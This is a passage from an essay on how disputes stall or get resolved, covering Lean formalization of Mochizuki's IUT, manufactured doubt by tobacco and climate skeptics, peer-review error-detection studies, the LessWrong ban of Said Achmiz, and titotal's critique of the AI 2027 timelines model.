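Boyd and Mochizuki also disagreed about whether a computer could settle the question. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are far too many steps for people. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language in which they write the definitions, the statement to be proved and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before.

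Scholze has used this method on his own work. In December 2020 he asked for volunteers to check a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen and wasn't completely sure of. Johan Commelin led the project, which finished in July 2022 (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). Lee points out that anyone unsure of a proof can formalize it and see whether any step fails.

Mochizuki now wants to formalize IUT in Lean. In October 2025 he saw no fundamental obstacle, but he expected meaningful results to take several more years. He thought the main problem was that no professional mathematician both understood IUT thoroughly and was an expert in Lean. The ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan has also started a project, LANA, to formalize the main theorems of anabelian geometry and verify IUT.

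In April 2026 Mochizuki reported some progress. He divides the work into five stages, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 because that step has received the most public attention. The later stages cover Theorem 3.11 itself, the first two papers, the earlier results they use and the numerical estimates. His group was still early in the first stage. It had written what he calls skeletal code for the last part of that step, but the code needed more detail before he could release it.

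Mochizuki says that this code already records the logic of the final portion in a form nobody can deny, but other people can't judge that claim until he releases it. The code assumes an intermediate statement that he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", which isn't in the original papers. He made it by moving one operation from the proof of the corollary into the preceding statement. Splitting a proof this way is legitimate, and his group is working on the other half. But a computer would also accept a program that assumed N × h ≤ h + e and deduced h ≤ e/(N − 1), and nobody has doubted that deduction. Readers of the code should find where the two kinds of values first appear on the same scale, and check whether the program proves that they can or assumes it.

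Mochizuki's estimate of several years now seems to overstate the labour involved. When he made it, nobody had finished formalizing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system Claude had done so in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean (TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*). Two months later Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of more than 7,000 pages. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* quotes an Axiom employee who called algebraic geometry a "huge black hole" in the mathematics that people had formalized until then.

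These programs translated mathematics that experts already accepted, whereas mathematicians dispute whether Corollary 3.12 has an argument to translate. Mochizuki expects that people in his own group will have to write the code for the first two stages. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most mathematicians still consider abc unproved. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto University, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to get specialists talking again, partly about approaches that avoid the disputed theory.

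### What a formal check could settle

A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would show that the conjecture is true. Xataka lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Computers and independent checking programs can answer most of these. People have to judge whether the statement is right, but the abc conjecture mentions only whole numbers, primes and powers, so any number theorist could do that in a few minutes. The copies and their labels wouldn't matter, because they don't appear in the statement.

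Boyd had predicted that Lean wouldn't help, because one side would write code that kept the copies apart, the other would write code that identified them, and they would go on arguing about whose code was right. That seems wrong about a complete proof of abc, but it could easily happen with Corollary 3.12 alone, which makes sense only after hundreds of pages of definitions. If Scholze and Stix formalized their simplified version and showed that it leads nowhere, Mochizuki would say again that it wasn't his theory. Mochizuki accepts that people can misunderstand what code verifies. He imagines a society that believes Pythagoras's theorem says x² × y² = z². Even if a computer proved x² + y² = z² for them, they would still think the theorem was false.

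The partial code could nevertheless give critics something specific to attack. Mochizuki's group hopes to put the specialist mathematics into "black boxes", results that the rest of the argument uses without relying on how they were proved, leaving a short, abstract argument. If they succeed, a critic can search for another structure that has every property the boxes assume but for which the conclusion is false, much as reviewers used 2SAT against claimed proofs that P ≠ NP. Mochizuki would then have to say which further property of his theory the argument uses.

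A formal proof might not show who was right about the original papers. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem may well be true, but the Lean check is no evidence for the written argument. Likewise, somebody who formalized a proof of abc might repair Corollary 3.12 or go around it. Mochizuki could then say he had been right since 2012, and Scholze and Stix could say the repair was the proof they had been asking for.

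The longer no formal proof appears, the more its absence will count against the theory, though it won't refute it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the corollary follows as Mochizuki says. Suppose his group has an 80% chance of releasing a complete formal proof within five years if it does, and no such proof is possible if it doesn't. If five years pass without one, the 10% should fall to about 2%. The 80% is a guess, but it should be higher now than in 2025 because computers can do much more of the work.

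Formal proofs also reduce how much anyone has to understand to check or dispute a result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude and that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he admitted he didn't yet fully understand parts of the argument. Within about a day, two organizations that support Lean and its main library had run the code through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Someone who still doubts the result can question the statement, the axioms or the checkers without following the argument, though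 mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true will have to read the proof.

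## How unfocused doubt stalls a debate

Computers can't check a forecast or a medical theory the way Lean checks a proof, so a critic can keep doubting it indefinitely. The debate can stall even if the critic is sincere and each question is reasonable.

Unfocused doubt stalls a debate partly because no answer counts as final. A critic who hasn't said what would satisfy him can respond to any evidence by asking for more, and the proponent can't tell whether she has nearly convinced him or made no difference.

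The doubter can also keep changing his objection. The forecaster shows him the testing records, and he asks what the health department counts as a case. She sends him the definition, and he asks why anybody should trust exponential curves. He is free to change the subject, but he should say whether he still has his earlier doubt, so that each good answer can bring them closer to settling the disagreement.

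Suppose a critic thinks there is an even chance that a forecast is wrong, and he can think of ten possible faults, each with a 5% chance of being the one that makes it wrong. If the forecaster rules out five of them, the chance that the forecast is wrong falls to 0.25/0.75, or one in three. If she rules out nine, it falls to about 9%. A critic who is as doubtful after nine good answers as he was at the start either has reasons he hasn't mentioned or is ignoring her answers.

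### Twenty minutes of doubt, ten hours of answers

Raising a doubt also takes less time than answering one. If a critic writes twenty one-line doubts in 20 minutes and the proponent needs 30 minutes to answer each, she will spend 10 hours answering them. If every answer prompts another doubt, then after two rounds the critic will have spent 40 minutes and the proponent 20 hours, or half a working week.

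The gap shrinks if the critic makes his doubts specific. Suppose he needs ten minutes to expand a one-line doubt by naming the step he questions and stating what would answer him, and this cuts her time to ten minutes as well. He probably won't do this for all twenty doubts. If he picks the four that worry him most, they each spend 40 minutes.

Questions that take a long time to answer can still be worth answering. If an undetected error would waste 20 hours of readers' time in total, a half-hour answer saves time on average when the question has more than a 2.5% chance of exposing one. Answering twenty questions would take 10 hours, so uncovering a single error would still save 10 hours overall. The proponent can also save time by answering a common doubt once, in public, and sending later critics the link.

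Proponents can also exploit the imbalance, because claims are easier to make than to check. A speaker can make 20 unsupported claims in 20 minutes that would take a fact-checker a day to work through. So an author who complains about questions that take little effort to ask should make sure she has supported her own published claims.

People who run projects often feel these costs more than their critics do. Elmore (2024), in *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, complains that effective altruists, who try to find the best ways of doing good, treat criticism as valuable in itself. She says that nobody tracks what people would have achieved if they hadn't stopped to deal with criticism, and that even a correct criticism may not be worth the distraction.

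One reader replied that journals have referees and newspapers have fact-checkers, but the movement's online forum relies mainly on readers to point out errors. Another reader mentioned someone who had stopped publishing criticism of AI safety organizations, partly because people assumed it was written in bad faith. Harsh replies to criticism can drive away useful critics too.

### "Doubt is our product"

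Some people have wanted a debate to stall. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product". He thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public had come to accept, and that it would create a controversy.

The company could go on selling cigarettes as long as smokers and legislators thought their safety was an open question, so it didn't have to show that they were safe. Similarly, in Wigmore's example of the investor, the man who opposes the investment gets his way if the investor stays in doubt.

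The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway wrote the best-known account of this strategy, *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They trace it to December 1953, when the heads of the big American tobacco companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm for help. The companies paid for research into other causes of cancer, and some of it was good science. Oreskes and Conway also follow a few prominent physicists who later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who had directed a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds.

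Manufactured doubt can be specific, however. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, discuss research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that resembles human estrogen. In one survey of low-dose studies, 90% of the government-funded studies linked the chemical to harm, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen. A company could cite such a study as a precise objection, backed by data, and others could answer it by inspecting the method and finding out about the rats.

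### Can anyone define harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner wanted to know when dissent slows science. They began with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The offer looks improper, but it is hard to say why. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and some do good work because they want money or fame. Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent is probably harmful if the dissenters care only about politics or profit. But some climate sceptics believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove anyone's motives.

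So they proposed four conditions that don't depend on motives. Dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry if:

1. wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science,
2. the dissenting research violates established standards in its field,
3. it avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public, and
4. those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

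When regulators ban a harmless chemical, its makers lose money (a producer risk), and when they allow a harmful one, the people exposed to it fall ill (a public risk). Biddle and Leuschner think dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful, but they don't claim that all harmful dissent meets them. They also say the conditions only work in societies like ours, where think tanks and newspapers can spread weak research widely. A bad paper attacking Einstein's account of simultaneity would waste very little time, because no industry would promote it.

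The main example is the "hockey stick" graph, which Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended in 1999. It shows Northern Hemisphere temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century after hundreds of years of much smaller changes. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, who weren't climate scientists, argued in 2003 that the data were bad, and in 2005 that the shape came from the way Mann's team had centred its tree-ring data.

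According to Biddle and Leuschner, the 2003 paper used an incorrect version of the data, and the 2005 paper discarded a real warming pattern as noise. Politicians used the papers anyway. Senator James Inhofe cited the first one against a climate bill. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired a House committee, wrote to Mann demanding his funding sources, his computer code and a detailed account of his work for the IPCC. Mann said that replying took a lot of time and legal advice.

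The case is less clear-cut than Biddle and Leuschner suggest. In their 2005 objection, McIntyre and McKitrick named a step, said what was wrong with it and claimed that it changed the result. In 2006 a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that the centring method could bias the shape of the curve, and didn't recommend it, but found that it made little difference to the temperatures. Asking for code can also be fair, as it was when Herndon asked for Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. Barton's letter differed because he asked for so much else and implied he could force Mann to comply when he couldn't.

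Most of the harm seems to have come from people repeating these objections after climate scientists had answered them. A specific objection works much like unfocused doubt if people keep raising it without mentioning the reply.

Biddle and Leuschner also worry that attacks make scientists timid. They cite studies that found IPCC reports tended to underestimate emissions and sea-level rise. One scientist told Oreskes and Conway that she preferred cautious estimates because they made her feel more "secure". But scientists have other reasons for caution, such as a traditional dislike of false alarms, and Biddle and Leuschner admit that the effect of attacks needs more investigation.

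### The case against such criteria

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that the core elements of harmful dissent are skewed research and effective publicity. It holds that severe consequences and political or commercial agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do harm.

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that none of the usual criteria reliably identifies harmful dissent, and that the usual measures against it can make things worse. If institutions can label dissent as harmful, they may frighten off honest dissenters, and the public may suspect scientists of hiding something. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy and be open about how far policy depends on values as well as facts.

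The four conditions handle some cases badly. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a paper on twelve children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The paper broke basic standards, and *The Lancet* later retracted it. Researchers spent years checking the claim, and some parents stopped vaccinating their children. But Wakefield's paper threatened the vaccine's makers rather than protecting them, so it fails the third condition. Biddle and Leuschner never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions, so this case doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that their test is a poor guide to which dissent is harmful.

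The second condition could also catch good dissent, because a dissenter may be right that the standard itself is mistaken.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann seem right that no list of criteria is reliable enough to justify silencing anyone. Scientists usually face the smaller question of whether to answer the same critic again, and they can settle that without judging his motives or working out who bears which risk. They can check whether someone has already answered the objection and whether the critic has responded to that answer. They should reconsider the objection if he has found a problem with the answer, but they can send him the earlier reply if he has only repeated himself.

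### What peer reviewers miss

Peer reviewers usually have no reason to stall a debate, and editors expect them to say what is wrong with a paper. Researchers have tested how well reviewers do this by planting errors in manuscripts.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported that they had added eight weaknesses to a paper the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent reports mentioned two of the eight on average.

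Sara Schroter and colleagues did something similar in 2008 with three papers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the papers had nine major and five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the papers as reports of randomized trials, so the reviewers were checking a familiar kind of study with well-known requirements.

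A reviewer who finds an average of 2.6 out of nine errors has about a 29% chance of spotting any one of them. If three reviewers worked independently and all the errors were equally easy to see, together they would find about 64% of them, or fewer than six. In practice they would probably find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Reviews that find no major errors are therefore fairly weak evidence that a paper has none. Suppose a paper has an even chance of containing one major error, and reviewers never report errors that aren't there. If three reviewers find nothing, the chance of an error only falls from 50% to about 26%.

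A reviewer in these experiments could make three correct, specific objections and still miss two-thirds of the serious faults, so a specific review can be far from thorough. But a reviewer who wrote only "I don't trust this trial" would have identified none of the planted errors, even though his distrust was justified.

Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback from editors had no clear effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied a lot between trials, so a modest benefit is still possible.

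### Lazy objections

Many reviewers dismiss a paper without naming an error. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, conference organizers use the term "lazy thinking" for dismissing a paper with a quick rule of thumb, such as saying that the results aren't surprising, or that they aren't novel, without citing any earlier work. Lazy thinking accounted for 24.3% of the review problems that authors reported at the field's main conference in 2023.

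Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, collected examples from 684 reviews of 476 papers. GPT-4 picked out passages that might show lazy thinking, and researchers with reviewing experience labelled 500 of them using 16 classes. The most common class was a request for extra experiments without a proper reason, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors.

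Agreement between the labellers was only 0.31 when they used the conference's own guidelines, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Better definitions and worked examples raised this to 0.52, and a new pair of labellers using the same materials reached 0.48. People can usually recognize an unproblematic comment, but they often disagree about exactly what is wrong with a bad one.

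Purkayastha and colleagues also had PhD students rewrite 50 reviews. Two students worked from the conference guidelines, and two others had both the guidelines and the labels. The judges found the second pair's versions more constructive in 70% of comparisons and less constructive in 25%. With only two students in each group, some of the difference may come from the individual students.

The labels describe how a reviewer argued, so a lazy objection can still be correct, for example when the paper contains nothing new. The labellers read the review but not the paper, and marked a passage as "not enough information" when they couldn't classify it without the paper. Authors who receive a lazy objection can ask which earlier work the reviewer has in mind, but they can't conclude from its laziness that their results are new.

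### An experiment with 20,000 reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment at a machine-learning conference, the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* describes their system of five language models, which read a submitted review and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper under review, and unprofessional remarks. Most of its suggestions concerned vagueness.

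The conference received 44,831 reviews, and the researchers randomly selected about half for feedback. The system sent suggestions on 18,946 of these. Most of the other selected reviews didn't seem to need any. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

That comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback. If we count all 22,467 selected reviews and assume nobody revised the ones without feedback, the figure is 22.4%. The effect is still at least 13 percentage points, which is large for feedback that reviewers could ignore.

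Some revisions clearly helped the authors. One reviewer had objected to an assumption in three theorems only because people consider it strong. After feedback, the reviewer cited two earlier works that went beyond the assumption and asked what prevented the authors from doing the same. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, though the paper already reported results for Llama 2. The reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

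In a third, less encouraging example, a reviewer complained that a paper on image classification didn't cover other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors now had something to answer, but they learned nothing more about why the reviewer doubted the paper. A language model can make a doubt look specific even when its questions don't reflect what the reviewer has in mind.

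Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose those 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites evidence that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly.

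In the discussions that followed, authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers in the feedback group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody had planted errors in these papers, so the experiment couldn't show whether reviewers became better at finding faults. It did show that a prompt costing about 50 cents a review leads many reviewers to make their objections clearer. To find out whether the objections also become more accurate, researchers could plant known errors and give feedback to half the reviewers.

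### The LessWrong dispute

Online forums have no editors to choose reviewers and no date when reviewing stops. In 2025 the moderators of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, banned Said Achmiz, one of its most persistent critics, for three years. He had spent years asking authors, often in a single line, to define their terms and give examples.

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, explained the decision. He said he had spent around 100 hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. In his account, Achmiz would open with an innocent-looking question or a brief criticism. The author would write a long reply, Achmiz would call it inadequate, and this would go on until the author gave up. If anyone objected to his tone, Achmiz would say he was only asking questions.

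Habryka guesses that a good answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. At that ratio, twenty one-minute questions would take an author 100 minutes to answer, rather than ten hours. Habryka compares this to an attack that overloads a website with requests, because a persistent critic can wear down any author, however good the work is. The critic can also leave at any time, while an author who stops replying seems to have lost.

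Achmiz believed that authors have to reply. In a comment that Habryka quotes, he wrote that an author who doesn't answer simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". He said that a good post would need only one question and one satisfactory answer, and that he asked such questions because hardly anyone else did.

Van Laar and Krabbe's rules support part of each position. They allow Achmiz to doubt the claims in a new post without explaining why, but not to treat an author's silence as proof of ignorance, since the author may be asleep or have 40 other comments to answer.

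*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a 2026 essay by a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts on the site, argues the other side. The friend describes sending Achmiz a confusing passage and rewriting it several times because he kept saying that he still didn't understand. The friend eventually cut a favourite analogy, which made the passage less entertaining but clear. The friend thinks most people would have politely said that the earlier version was fine.

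The essay's best argument is that Habryka describes how Achmiz's criticisms affected people without asking whether the criticisms were correct. One of Habryka's examples is a thread under a post about yeast by Benjamin Hoffman. In the first comment, Achmiz put two quotations from the post side by side and added only "Hm." Hoffman claimed that his explanation would let readers make hard cider from apples. Achmiz replied by citing instructions that say simple methods give poor results.

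"Hm" leaves the author to guess what is wrong. The cider objection names a claim and gives evidence against it, and Hoffman could have checked it. Achmiz could have saved them both some time by starting with an objection like that.

Habryka also compares forums with mathematics seminars, where people who keep asking easily answered questions lose the audience's patience. Achmiz disputes the comparison and invites readers to look up his requests for examples and count how many authors easily answered them. That count would be useful because he was wasting authors' time if most could have answered in a minute, but finding a real weakness in their posts if most had no examples to give.

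Habryka instead counts about 192,000 words across four threads that grew out of disputes about Achmiz. The total shows how much effort the conflict took, but Achmiz's questions weren't the only cause, since moderators wrote a good deal of the text. Habryka himself posted about 40 comments in one thread.

The moderators tried milder measures first. They let authors ban individual users from their own posts, and Achmiz's friend thinks this was enough. Habryka says it failed because Achmiz publicly attacked authors who used it. In 2023 the moderators limited Achmiz to three comments a week on any post for three months, and Habryka says his behaviour improved for a while afterwards.

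Habryka acknowledges what the site may lose. He worries about forums where everyone sneers, but also about professional networks where nobody criticizes anything, and he thinks Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming one of those. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, had written earlier that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and his first few on a post were usually worthwhile, but that the long exchanges afterwards caused trouble. That suggests limiting how often a critic can reply in one thread, which would keep most of the useful questions and limit the burden on the author.

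## The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

Arnold was worried about long, unproductive exchanges. The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model, which began in June 2025, was longer than most but productive, mainly because the critic had read the other side's code.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote about isolated demands for rigor, wrote the text. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they created the scenario because they didn't think there were good ones that tried to follow events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

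One of several research supplements to the story forecast when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist writing as titotal reviewed this supplement and its code and concluded that the model was bad. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, although he disagreed with much of it.

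### Two ways to extend a trend

The forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, and defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each system about eight times on every task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people need. If the curve gives an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks, the system's 80% horizon is one hour.

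The AI 2027 model starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends it until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought that would take a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching those horizons from 15 minutes takes about 16 and 10 doublings.

In the exponential case, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, following the same formula as the epidemic forecast: H = H0 × 2^(t/T0), where H0 is the starting horizon and T0 is the doubling time. In the superexponential case, which AI 2027 gave a 45% chance, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6.

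AI 2027 then shortened the time further in every case, because its authors expected AI systems to speed up AI research. So even the "exponential" curve grows faster than an exponential in calendar time. titotal thought the name was misleading, and the authors later added a clarification.

### An infinite horizon after 45 months

The supplement described the superexponential curve in words, so titotal worked out the equation. Let α be the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, here 0.1.

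1. The first n doublings take t = T0 + T0(1 − α) + … + T0(1 − α)^(n−1) months.
2. This is a geometric series, and it adds up to t = (T0/α) × [1 − (1 − α)^n].
3. Solving for the number of doublings gives n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α).
4. The horizon is H0 × 2^n, so H = H0(1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α)).

With the authors' numbers, the exponent is about −6.58 and H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). At 4.5 months, the term in brackets is 0.9 and the horizon is 30 minutes, as expected. At 45 months, the term is zero, and raising it to a negative power makes the horizon infinite, because infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months. For later dates, the formula gives complex numbers, which can't be lengths of time.

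| Months after the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million working years |

A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation before then, as the epidemic model was, and titotal accepted this. The more serious objection was that the date of the breakdown, T0/α, depends on neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The model therefore has to reach both forecasters' thresholds before month 45, as it would a threshold of a trillion years.

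AI 2027 allowed for uncertainty in T0 but fixed α at 10% without much explanation. A simulation that began in April 2025 would reach an infinite horizon in October 2032 (after 90 months) if α were 5%, and in October 2027 (after 30 months) if it were 15%. Lifland had already put a range on α in an update he released around the time of the critique.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median (the date it was equally likely to arrive before or after) was 2035.

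The new starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter, which means about 36 extra doublings. In the exponential case, these take more than 13 years, which is why the median is so late. In the superexponential case, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's figure of a month and a half after about 45 months instead of 29, so starting with a system that can do practically nothing adds little more than a year.

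The authors had a good reply to the Reddit test, which lowered the starting horizon but left the first doubling time unchanged. They think the doubling time depends on how capable the systems already are, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. Suppose a doubling takes 4.5 months at 15 minutes, and each earlier one took longer by the same proportion. Then the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and getting to 15 minutes takes about 160 years.

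That answers the charge of absurdity but gives no reason to choose 10%. The test had also shown readers how much the date depends on T0 and α, which was hard to see in the supplement.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland first replied in a comment that also spoke for Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors. They conceded several points:

- They had published and shared a graph of rising time horizons that many readers took for the model's forecast. It didn't come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland plotted it against real runs of the simulation and agreed that it wasn't typical of them.
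- They withdrew an argument for superexponential growth, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counts the other way. If one model comes out seven months after training and another, two years later, comes out after one month, the company needed 30 months to make that progress, not 24.
- The supplement had a second method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. titotal showed that the horizons it assumed for that date didn't fit the trend in METR's data. The authors liked this analysis and said that perhaps RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model at all.

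They also paid titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for people who found mistakes.

titotal made a mistake too. The supplement fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal was right about that, but also wrote that the supplement left these dates out, and called this its clearest falsehood. In fact they were in a table. titotal corrected the passage and apologized.

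The most consequential error came to light when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that help from AI made AI research about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated a speedup of 3% to 30%. titotal blamed a badly chosen equation. The model's developers later found a bug. The code interpolated between today's research speed and the speed with superhuman coders, but Lifland had meant to interpolate between the two speedups (each speed minus one). As a result, the model had research running at 3.06 times its normal speed halfway to superhuman coders, instead of 1.87 times.

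Fixing the bug moved the median date back by nine months. Like Lewis with the ocean paper, titotal had found a real discrepancy but was wrong about its cause. The authors admit that they hadn't compared the model with the past before publishing it, and say they would have caught the bug if they had.

### What they disputed

Lifland and his coauthors still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. In their first comment, they said the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited the comment to say it might. In a full reply, which gave their views as of early December 2025, they defended superexponential growth more strongly than they had in April.

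The original supplement tentatively suggested that a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon. titotal rejected the idea, arguing that an infinite horizon would mean doing a task that takes a person forever. The full reply says this misreads the definition, under which an AI has an infinite horizon if it succeeds often enough at every task people can do, however long the task takes. If such an AI is possible, and developers can build it with finite computing power, growth in the time horizon has to become faster than exponential at some point.

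AI 2027 is right about the definition, and its conclusion follows from its assumptions. But the conclusion only covers what happens eventually. AI 2027 accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. In that case, a curve that grows faster than exponentially from the first month would give dates that are too early.

They also argue that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialized knowledge does. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should then be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal doubted this for current AI, which learns from examples, because there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

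Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for the curve. They implied that his formula bends too sharply at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected the trend to bend noticeably somewhere between weeks and months. He reported this result but kept the formula because he hadn't found a better one that was equally simple.

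METR's data couldn't settle which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. One has the time horizon reaching infinity before 2030, while the other puts it at a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story, whose predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 team said they liked this part and would happily have published it on their own blog.

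The two sides agreed about the data but disagreed about what to do with so little of it. titotal wanted a model to have strong theoretical support or a good record of matching the evidence before people acted on it. The AI 2027 team wanted to include everything they thought important and to use their judgement where they had no measurements.

### Does a critic owe a better model?

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that their forecast was, "unfortunately", the best in the world, and challenged others to do better. titotal declined to offer a replacement, saying it would probably be very shaky too.

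Most of these objections didn't require titotal to have an alternative model. The code interpolated the wrong quantity, for example, and fixing it changed the predicted date. If critics had been required to bring their own model, the bug would have stayed in the code.

But Lifland called the model "least bad", and anyone who disputes that comparison should name a better model. titotal could have pointed to METR's report, which extended the long-term trend with a doubling time of about seven months. titotal's version of that curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. This approach leaves out any speedup from AI research, which the authors consider a serious omission, but it also relies on far fewer guessed numbers. Neither side showed that its preferred model forecasts better, which was not yet possible in 2025.

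A model can be the best available and still deserve very little weight, or as one commenter put it, forecasts aren't graded on a curve. Another commenter thought readers should treat the supplement as a check that its authors' views weren't wildly at odds with known trends, rather than as the source of those views. That seems close to how the authors used it, since Lifland's own median was 2030, while his two models gave August 2027 and December 2028.

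The AI 2027 forecasters' argument is strongest when someone has to make a decision. They give the example of a person choosing whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. If she ignores AI forecasts because they are speculative, she is in effect betting that AI won't change her profession soon. titotal recommended choosing plans that work in very different futures. The forecasters mostly agreed, but added that these plans should also work if AI advances quickly.

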